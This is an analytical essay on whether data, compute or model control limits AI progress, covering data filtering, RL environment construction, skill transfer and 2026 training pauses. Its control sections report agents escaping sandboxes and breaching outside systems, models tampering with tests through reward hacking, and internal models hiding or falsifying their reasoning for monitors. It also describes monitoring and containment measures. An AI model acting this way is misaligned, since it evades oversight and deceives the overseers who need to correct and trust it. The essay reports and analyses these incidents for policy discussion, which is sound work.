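*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, measured how much the choice of text matters. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different selections from 24 trillion tokens of lightly cleaned web text. Every run used 1.4 trillion tokens, so each took the same compute, about 6 × 10^22 operations. One run used the text as it was, and the others used only the tenth that a filter ranked best.

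The standard filter, DCLM-Baseline, selects pages that resemble simple explanations and answers to instructions. The researchers' filter selects pages that resemble practice questions from a chosen set of tests. The researchers removed text that overlapped with the real test questions.

| Selection of text | Average score on ten tests | Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63.3 | 54.6 |
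| Standard filter | 64.8 | 63.1 |
| New filter, aimed at 39 other tests | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| New filter, aimed at the ten tests | 66.5 | 62.6 |

The best selection beat the unfiltered text by 3.2 points on average, a gain that would otherwise take a lot of compute. Across more than 500 smaller training runs, models trained on text chosen by the new filter matched the scores of models trained on unfiltered text with about a fifth of the compute.

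The experiment also showed that no text is good for everything. The model with the best average in the table scored 44.2 on the 39 other tests, while the model that used the standard filter scored 46.3. In shorter runs, choosing pages that resembled GitHub, the main site for sharing code, lowered the average on the ten tests from 56.0 to 52.3. A filter can also improve a model's skill only if the web contains text that teaches that skill.

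Filtering also matters less as compute grows. In the Apple study, the best filter kept the top 3% of the text at 10^20 operations but the top 30% at 10^23. To test what happens when compute is no obstacle, Mohri and colleagues applied five common filters to a small sample of the web and trained models of various sizes repeatedly on the results. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the filtered versions. Large models even improved when given extra pages with the words in random order.

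They estimate that, for the whole 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter becomes the best option at around 10^30 operations, 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4. Even if the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach only about 1.4 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2028. Until runs reach 10^30, good filtering should keep saving compute, though probably less than in the small experiments.

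Better data may also explain part of what researchers have credited to better algorithms. Forethought finds it plausible that a large fraction of the measured gains in training efficiency came from data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls data the real driver of progress. He points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and argues that rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy training tricks that way. The short gap is weak evidence for his view, because training tricks can also spread in other ways. Laboratories that release open models often publish their methods, and researchers change employers.

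### How experts build an RL environment

Developers use RL environments to teach skills that models learn poorly from web text. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories, give a copy of Excel as an example. The model receives raw data and a request for a table of revenue by region, and a grader compares its spreadsheet with a reference solution. Other environments imitate a Bloomberg terminal or a holiday-home booking site.

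Mechanize, a company of about 35 people that makes software-engineering tasks for AI laboratories, says that one engineer handles each task from start to finish, which takes about a week.

The engineer first finds something that current coding agents do badly. New hires usually underestimate the agents, so the company suggests making a first idea ten times harder. Next the engineer writes a grader, which combines automatic tests with a checklist for another AI model to apply. Tests are consistent, but they work only if the instructions spell out exactly what the program should look like. A model with a checklist can judge a wider range of solutions, but may score the same work differently on different days.

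Most of the week goes into checking the grader. The engineer runs the task on frontier models, reads what they did, fixes the grader and runs the task again. In one faulty task, the model was supposed to push its finished code to the main branch of a project. It made its own copy of the project and pushed the code to the main branch there, but the grader checked the original and gave a score of zero. Other faults allow reward hacking, which Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named as a top concern. Finally, the engineer has to explain why frontier models fail the task, to show that they lack a skill and that the task is fair.

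A task must also have the right difficulty. In a common form of RL, the model attempts the same task many times, and training favours whatever the better attempts did. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model has no better attempts to learn from. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one said that laboratories might drop a task once the rate reached about 70%. Tasks therefore stop being useful as models improve, but the software around them stays useful for longer. OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, at about $20,000 each, and Kourabi and Patel note that developers can reuse such copies for later models.

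Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu explain why laboratories might be willing to pay more. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a task and writes 500,000 tokens each time. At $15 per million tokens, the price of Grok 4, the attempts cost $480. If the laboratory uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400, so buying a worse task to save a few hundred dollars makes little sense. All three work at Mechanize, which sells expensive tasks, and $15 is a retail price that includes the seller's margin. But the argument holds as long as the attempts cost about as much as the task.

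### Whether there are enough experts

Specialised startups like Mechanize make many of these tasks. Older data companies such as Mercor and Surge also sell them and can quickly find large numbers of contractors. AI laboratories build some themselves, partly to keep their plans secret. Companies such as Salesforce and Slack are natural partners for environments based on their own software.

Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, thinks a lack of human expertise limits the companies that build training environments for AI models. His company makes tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. Good tasks need people skilled at such attacks, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire", he says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He expects companies that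 expand too quickly to "just produce slop".

One founder told Barber and Denain nearly the opposite, that finding experts "isn't that hard" but managing them and checking their work is. Both can be right, because the world has millions of accountants but very few people who can reliably break the defences of a frontier model. For common professions, the shortage is of people who can tell whether a contractor's task is sound, or whether the contractor secretly had a chatbot write it. Developers can train more people to do that, and AI models already do part of the checking at Mechanize. For rare specialities, paying more mostly moves the same few experts between companies.

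### Whether one skill helps with another

The number of experts that developers need depends on transfer, which is how much training on one kind of work improves a model at another. If a few thousand coding tasks also made a model better at legal work, developers wouldn't need to build thousands of legal tasks.

Skills learned on some coding tasks transfer well to others. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gave the coding model Kimi K2.7 Code further RL training on 1,700 expert-built tasks. The model improved on all six coding benchmarks in the study, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On one benchmark, which requires hours of work on a single program, far longer than any training task, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. It also tested its programs against the original request more often, whereas before the extra training it had tended to test them against its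 own code. Checking work against the original request would be useful in many jobs.

At Mechanize's pace of one task per engineer per week, 1,700 tasks would take 35 engineers about a year. A large laboratory could easily afford that for coding, but repeating it for every profession would be a lot of work if nothing carried over from one to the next.

Some skills do carry over between different kinds of computer use. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict what a computer would return after an agent's next action. After RL on text terminals alone, the model's prediction score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 on terminals, and it also rose on software engineering (52.0 to 63.5), web search (20.2 to 32.0) and calls to outside tools (53.5 to 58.5). However, predicting what a search engine will return is easier to transfer than doing good research with one, so this is only indirect evidence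 about whether skill at the work itself carries over.

Transfer from checkable to open-ended tasks looks weaker. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), researchers at the University of California, Riverside, changed only the type of prompt and the source of the reward, keeping the training method and the number of prompts fixed. Training on answers that a program could check made models better at reasoning, but their gains in open-ended conversation levelled off early. Training on open-ended prompts, with a second model predicting which answers people would prefer, improved conversation more and also brought large gains in reasoning and coding. Transfer therefore seems to depend on the direction, and the widely used checkable tasks may be less useful for general ability. The founder of one environment company similarly told Barber and Denain that mathematics problems are easy to produce but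 help less with other skills.

No public experiment has settled whether a model trained on software tasks can quickly become good at a job such as managing a factory. Most published studies train a model in a single field and report its gains there, as *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes. AI laboratories know more than outsiders do, and they keep buying separate training environments for different kinds of office work. This suggests that skills don't transfer between kinds of work well enough to rely on, although the laboratories may just want to improve faster at the jobs their customers pay for.

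### Why models need so many demonstrations

Dwarkesh argues that developers will need demonstrations from human experts in every field. RL can strengthen a correct approach only after the model has produced it, so someone first has to train the model until it sometimes succeeds. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample solutions and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. Data companies advertise for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers who can write realistic securities filings.

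Data may be the limit because models need so much of it. By Dwarkesh's estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, whereas frontier models train on tens or hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. He doesn't think evolution explains the gap, because the human genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is too small to contain what a brain learns over a lifetime.

Larger models learn more from the same data, but the Chinchilla formula implies a limit to this gain. When a developer balances size and data as well as possible for a given amount of compute, the penalty for limited size is about 0.82 times the penalty for limited data (0.28/0.34). An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so its data penalty could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. Since the data penalty is inversely proportional to D^0.28, where D is the amount of training data,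 the model would need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the factor is about 7. Dwarkesh rounds it to 10, which is still far smaller than 50,000.

The comparison with people is a little unfair, because a frontier model learns far more subjects and languages than any person does. It can also learn some things from a few pages of instructions without further training. Forethought considers this kind of learning much more efficient than training, though still limited. But models still need a lot of data, and making them bigger won't by itself remove that need. Someone would have to find a better way for them to learn.

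### Work that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that better learning would not be enough, because for most work there is no data to learn from. He distinguishes between text about a task and a record of someone doing it. A programmer's code is the work itself, and GitHub holds huge amounts of it. Reed says there is no equivalent for closing a round of investment in a young company. Business books and news articles describe negotiations, but they rarely contain the hundreds of small decisions that went into one.

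A model that has read only descriptions may learn to give advice that sounds right. Reed's example is the board game Dominion. There is plenty of strategy advice for it online, but Anthropic's Claude still doesn't play it very well. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

Much of the missing knowledge is tacit, meaning that skilled people use it but cannot write it down. Transformer describes one way to capture it, in which every employee at the chipmaker TSMC would wear a camera, narrate the job and answer the AI's questions. Reed thinks developers would need months of such recordings just to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. McIntyre thinks recordings of people at work are too unstructured for current training methods.

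Reed doubts that simulation can supply the missing data. Whether a new product is good depends on what millions of customers choose, and those choices don't exist until someone offers them the product. The only way to get such data is to use AI in the real economy.

This argument is strongest for jobs whose results depend on other people's reactions, and weaker for office work on a computer, which a company can record cheaply. Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job within four months. He expects this to be enough because he assumes automated AI research will already have produced a much better learning method. With today's methods, 300 years of recordings might teach a model little unless people who know the job carefully prepared them.

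### Self-driving cars and companies' private data

Self-driving cars are the usual example of how long it can take to collect data from the real world. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Dwarkesh estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of general experience.

The speed at which a system can gather data matters as well as the amount. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, because it could play an enormous number of games and losing did no harm. Developers of self-driving cars also improve their systems through repeated practice, but their work has taken decades. According to Transformer's summary of their study, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute the difference to safety and practical limits, which slow every round of learning on real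 roads.

The driving example applies better to surgery or running a power grid than to bookkeeping. A model can repeatedly ruin a copy of a company's accounts without hurting anyone, and copying accounting software is much easier than simulating a busy junction. Driving also shows that developers can overcome this kind of data shortage, since Waymo now runs taxis without drivers, although it took many years and a lot of money to develop that single skill.

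In other fields the data exists, but its owners won't share it. A bank's records of which loans defaulted, or a manufacturer's notes on its production problems, can give the company an advantage. If an AI developer trained on them, competitors could buy the same knowledge. Forethought reports that the most successful sales pitch for business AI is currently a promise never to train on the customer's data.

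Davidson expects this resistance to weaken. An AI developer could pay a company more for its data than the company would ever earn from keeping it, perhaps in the developer's own shares. Or the developer could train a separate model that only that company may use. This would protect the company's advantage, but a thousand companies might each have to teach a model much the same thing. Davidson admits that some owners may refuse anyway, because they distrust the developer or want to keep running their own business, and that employees may resist training their replacements.

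So far, some companies have worked with AI developers and others have resisted them. Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, has a partnership with Anthropic, and Shopify and Stripe work with OpenAI on shopping. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over an agent that shops for users. Reed thinks that owners of private data have much more bargaining power than they realise. If so, a shortage of private data would hold back wide use of AI in particular industries more than it would hold back the training of stronger models.

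### Work that a program can check

AI advanced very fast in mathematics in 2026 and proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This counts against the broad claim that models need expert demonstrations of everything they learn to do, because experts had no proofs of these conjectures to demonstrate.

In mathematics, developers can get new training data without an expert for each problem. A model writes many problems and solutions, a program checks the solutions, and the correct ones go into the next round of training. A program that checks formal proofs stays accurate however many it checks, and confident writing doesn't affect its results. With enough compute, developers can repeat this process as often as they like.

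Mathematicians have also published a great many proofs, which, like code, are a written record of the work itself. This additional advantage makes it harder to say what caused the progress. Reed's argument implies that the written record would matter most. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, which suggests that a reliable grader can be enough, but chess has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly. Law would be a better test of which advantage matters more, because it has an enormous written record and no reliable automatic grader.

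Even code can only partly be checked automatically. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which models fix faults in real software projects. Reed cites a finding that the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. A program can pass every test and still be so badly organised that nobody wants to maintain it. Developers can use another model to judge the quality of the code, as Mechanize does, but then someone has to check that model's judgments.

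Many office tasks fall between mathematics and law. A grader can tell whether an expense report has the right totals and receipts. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories favour such tasks because they are valuable and easy to measure. Dwarkesh accepts that developers can train models to do common tasks like these, even if the training is very inefficient, because the cost is spread over billions of uses. For such work, a shortage of data causes delay and expense, but enough money can probably overcome it before the end of 2028.

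Rare decisions with slow results are much harder to train for. A company may buy another business only once every few years, and it may take several more to learn whether the purchase was a mistake.

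## The case that controlling the models is the limit

A developer with all the chips and training data it can use may still end up with a model it can't trust. The claim that this is what limits AI progress has two versions. The weaker is that unreliable models can't do valuable work. The stronger is that developers will have to hold back models they can't control, however useful those models might be.

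### Unreliable models and valuable work

The weaker claim is most plausible for agents, because a long task gives them many chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will complete the task about 90% of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but it shows why a small gain in reliability can matter more than a large gain in knowledge.

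How reliable a model has to be depends on how much harm a mistake does and how easily someone can catch it. Suppose an agent saves an insurer $20 on every claim it processes, and a serious mistake costs $2,000. The insurer loses money if the agent makes more than one such mistake in 100 claims. But if a clerk can check each result for $5 and catches nearly every mistake, the insurer can tolerate a much higher error rate. Programmers can similarly run tests on an agent's code before they use it.

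The weaker claim is false as a general statement. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in one quarter of 2026 although its models still made mistakes, so customers evidently found plenty of uses for them. The claim is more convincing for work that one hidden error can ruin. Even there, unreliability is only one reason organisations are slow to adopt AI.

Much of the unreliability of models may not be a control problem. A model that recommends the wrong dose of a drug because it never learned the right one lacks knowledge, and more data or a larger model might fix that. Control is the problem when a model can do the job properly but does something else, such as deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program. Mistakes due to ignorance should become rarer as models improve, but deliberate shortcuts may not, because a more capable model is also better at finding them.

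### Why developers might have to hold models back

The stronger claim starts from the fact that some useful skills are also dangerous. A model that can find security flaws for a program's owner can find them for a criminal too. It may also find flaws in the systems its developer uses to contain it. This second danger begins in training, when a model can often run code, so even a developer that doesn't release such a model has to control it.

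Safeguards take time to build and test. If models improve faster than safeguards do, a developer will eventually have to choose between waiting and taking a risk it had promised not to take.

By 2025, several companies had written such promises into their safety policies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the company has protections in place. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold without sufficient safeguards. If a model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. For example, a model would reach Critical in cybersecurity if it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected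 systems and develop ways to exploit them, all without human help.

OpenAI set these rules for itself. An internal group of its leaders recommends safeguards, top management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### OpenAI's pauses from July to October 2026

In July and September 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of the environments where the company was testing or training them. In July, they also broke into other companies' systems.

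After the July incident, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could continue. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced this pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

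The other reason for slowing down was a new model called Astra, which had played no part in the July incident. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development because of safety concerns.

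The August announcement set out what a research project needed before it could go ahead. Code written by a model had to run in a more strictly isolated environment, or sandbox. OpenAI cut riskier projects off from the internet and arranged its networks so that one breach would not lead to others. It also began using its own models to simulate attacks on these barriers.

RL training and evaluations in which advanced models could use tools also needed closer monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can see. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are supposed to pause the work if there appears to be a breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This monitoring uses substantial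 compute.

OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. The company first did smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the model behaved, test the safeguards and gather more evidence that the model was aligned (acting as its developers intended). It restarted the large run on August 28, as it reported four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). The hold had lasted more than two weeks, and less than two months if it began after the July incident. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

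In the same document, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold and judged the new safeguards good enough for release. It released the model to the public that week as GPT-6 Astra, less than a month after the first warning. Initially, only a small group of testers had access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI warned other users that the safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

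The second pause began on September 20. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers continued as usual. This time the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than July's, but decided not to restart the training run where it happened. The reward in that run already penalised such escapes, so OpenAI planned a new run with additional alignment training.

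OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, after barring frontier training from live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes further controls. The company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before employees can use it and another before the public can.

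OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI considers this a long-term aim because each new level of capability can bring new behaviour.

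The September pause covered OpenAI's newest models, so it probably interrupted the large run again, just over three weeks after the run restarted. It is unclear whether this was the run OpenAI abandoned.

OpenAI's resumption of training didn't mean that the environment was secure. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, a Chinese news item from late October, notes that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had just found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents.

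Anthropic took a different public position in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company published a 186-page risk report and considered a pause unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. According to 北京商报, though, Anthropic responded to incidents of its own by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, freezing the settings of some RL environments and pausing non-essential training.

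### Warnings from executives and staff

In early September, days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes this alongside similar warnings from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing both companies of racing towards systems they might not be able to control.

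Pachocki's warning carries weight because he knows OpenAI's unreleased models and the company profits from moving fast. He was warning about the near future and did not claim that the limit had already been reached. OpenAI was training its next models at the time.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that by November many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told her that these models were far ahead of the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Others thought the problem could be solved.

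OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security.

The report is important evidence, but it can't show how common these views are. The two companies employ thousands of people, and the most worried employees have the most reason to talk to a journalist. We also can't infer how long better safeguards would take to build from a belief that today's are inadequate. Anthropic's delay is more concrete evidence because it affected pre-training, while OpenAI paused only later stages.

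### Technical, chosen and imposed limits

People can mean three things when they say that control limits progress. Developers face a technical limit if no method they know will produce the model they want. They face a chosen limit if they could continue but decide the risk is too high. They face an imposed limit if a government stops them.

Reward hacking can limit progress even at a company that doesn't care about safety. Once a model trained on programming tasks has learned to tamper with the tests that grade it, more compute makes it better at tampering rather than programming. If nobody knew how to build a grader that the model couldn't fool, this kind of training would stop producing useful gains.

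OpenAI's pauses were limits it chose for technical reasons. Its chips still worked, and it could have continued training at greater risk. The abandoned run comes closer to a technical limit, because a penalty for escaping had not reliably prevented an escape. But OpenAI could start a new run with different training, so at most it had reached the limit of one method.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI also restricted the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the wider arrangement as licensing in practice. A June executive order had called only for a voluntary framework, with government access to top models up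 to 30 days before release.

Anthropic had already trained the two models, so the order limited their release and use for 19 days but did not directly prevent the company from training others. The government decided to end the order, and no research result could have guaranteed that decision.

The distinction affects who has to slow down. A technical limit applies to every developer that uses the same methods, unless one finds a better one. A chosen limit applies only to the company that chose it, and one imposed by a government usually applies only within that country. Better control methods might ease all three limits, but only a technical limit can't be lifted without them. A company can change its policy, and a government can withdraw an order, even if no one has learned how to make models safer.

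### How much the delays slowed progress

The two pauses in OpenAI's training lasted about 25 days in total. Frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year, so a company 25 days behind that trend has about 10% less compute for its largest run on any given date. This estimate probably exaggerates the loss from the pauses, because they mainly affected RL and some of the chips could do other work, but it leaves out the longer hold on the largest run and the time engineers spent on security.

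The delays look more serious over the summer alone. From July 1 to October 1, OpenAI paused RL on its latest models for about 27% of the time. At that rate, nine months of RL would take just over a year. But three months is too short to establish a rate, and OpenAI used the pauses to build protections that could make later pauses less frequent.

OpenAI kept developing stronger models despite the first pause. It released GPT-6 Astra soon afterward, and by mid-November customers could use a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In early September, according to Axios, the company revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics.

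Companies also have reasons to advertise restraint. A pause can reassure customers after a security failure, and a warning about a model's power makes the model sound impressive. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI announced its first pause. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, who points out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits while its leaders called for caution.

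The security problems were probably real and not invented for publicity, because OpenAI abandoned a training run, rebuilt parts of its research systems and reported significant costs and delays. But mixed motives make the length of a pause hard to interpret. OpenAI decided when its own evidence of safety was good enough, so a company under more commercial pressure might have restarted sooner, and a more cautious one later.

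A company can easily drop a limit it has set for itself. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Critics cited the decision in a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as its later delays show, but it is no longer committed to doing so.

Competition makes such promises hard to keep. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, discusses this in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* A company that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety, but when the lead runs out, it has to resume development or fall behind. Dwarkesh estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which gives a rough idea of the time available, although the leading companies may have longer because of their unreleased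 models.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited competition with China as a reason not to stop at all. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said in September. His argument depends on the assumption that China would continue whatever the United States did.

Carlsmith disputes that racing is always the rational choice, and gives an example with two countries. If your country rushes to build superintelligence first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%. If the rival will rush anyway, building it first is better for you, since the risk is lower and you prefer your own country to lead.

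When the rival is willing to wait, the answer can change. Suppose a future led by your country is worth 1, one led by the rival is worth v, and extinction is worth 0. Suppose also that if both countries wait, the future is worth the average of the first two, (1 + v)/2. Rushing is then worth 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, while waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Waiting is better unless v is below about 0.11, which means you think a future led by the rival is worth less than about a ninth of one led by your country.

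The percentages are illustrative, and the result depends on both sides taking the danger seriously, because a government that expects little risk may rush whatever its rival does. But the example explains why people who doubt that one company can stop for long may still support a joint slowdown. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for frontier companies to act together and for governments to change the companies' incentives and help monitor them. A limit that one company had chosen could then become mandatory for all the major companies.

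### Why the limit could bind suddenly

A delay of only a few weeks in 2026 doesn't rule out a much longer one in 2027 or 2028. As long as existing safeguards can handle each new model, better safeguards do little to speed up releases. Once existing safeguards are no longer enough, a developer that refuses to take the extra risk can release new models only as fast as it improves its safeguards.

An invented example shows how abrupt this could be. Suppose the capability of new models doubles every six months, while the capability that safeguards can handle doubles every nine. If safeguards can at first handle models 50% more capable than the current ones, they cause no delay for about ten months. After that, the capability of released models doubles every nine months instead of six, even though chips and training methods are no scarcer.

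Several safeguards could also fail at once because they depend on the same assumption. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Mills's sources told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, which would make many existing methods useless. Fixing one security flaw at a time would then no longer be enough.

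OpenAI's experience allows a more hopeful view. Its September alarm took minutes, and Astra respected explicit security restrictions more reliably than its predecessor. Stronger models can also help find weaknesses in their own containment. Safeguards may therefore improve along with capabilities, at least while developers can trust the models that do the checking.

The prediction of a sudden limit is hard to disprove, since its supporters can say after every successful release that the limit hasn't arrived yet. A growing gap between internal and public models would be only weak evidence for it, since releases can be late for other reasons. Better evidence would be a company holding back a finished model for many months because it couldn't get the model to meet the company's own safety requirements, even though customers wanted the model and the company had the chips to offer it.

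Such a delay would limit release first, because the company could still use the model internally to help train its successor. The same problem would stop the company from building a stronger model only if it could no longer contain the current one during training or internal use, as OpenAI feared in September.

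## The case that none of the three sets the pace

Shortages of data, chips and reliable control have all caused delays, yet AI models have kept improving. One explanation is that researchers keep finding methods that need less of whatever is scarce, so no shortage lasts long enough to matter much. A separate argument, about the wide use of models rather than the training of stronger ones, is that AI's effects depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change the way they work. If so, a sudden abundance of chips or data would make little difference outside the laboratories.

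### How researchers measure better methods

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method takes 10^22 operations to reach a certain loss and a new one takes 10^21, the gain is 10. Researchers can estimate these gains by comparing published models from different years, or by training a model with and without a particular improvement.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 230 models and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimated total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold.

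If that rate continued and a laboratory's compute stopped growing today, by the end of 2028 better methods would let the laboratory train a model that would take almost nine times as much compute to train now. The compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that pace it takes about 16 months to grow that much. Methods alone would therefore make up for well over half of the lost growth, so a shortage of chips would slow progress without stopping it.

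This calculation assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate without more compute. That is hard to confirm from history, because compute grew as methods improved throughout the period.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and replaced its modern features with older ones. Most of the features individually saved less than half of the compute. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. All the improvements they tested, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given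 21.7, but the improvements partly overlapped.

Published estimates for inventions they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold. That was still 290 times too small.

The researchers then trained both types of network at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extrapolation, they estimated the advantage at about 77-fold for 2017 training budgets and 352-fold for 2023 budgets, even for an early version of the transformer. Larger training runs were enough to raise the advantage without any improvement to the transformer.

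A second gain also grew with scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models and relatively little for more data. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this advice in 2022. Following the old advice wastes little compute in small runs but more and more as runs grow, so at the scale of 2023 runs the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain.

Everything else in the reconstruction contributed only a 2.6-fold gain. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, and the earlier estimate was 6.5 times that. On a logarithmic scale, where successive multiplications add up, the two gains that depend on scale make up 88% of the reconstructed total. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about 20% of all gains, but warned that this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute effectively.

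The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the older model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts model, a transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. Its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as training compute grows, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as the researchers assume, each tenfold increase slightly more than doubles the advantage over the LSTM. That advantage would stop growing if training compute did.

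This is a serious problem for the idea that better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Most of the measured gain came from methods that made growing amounts of compute more productive. For a developer who never used more than 10^16 operations, methods might have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did. A shortage could also lead developers to overlook good ideas, because an invention that matters at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment. The gains from better methods are therefore partly evidence that compute is the limit.

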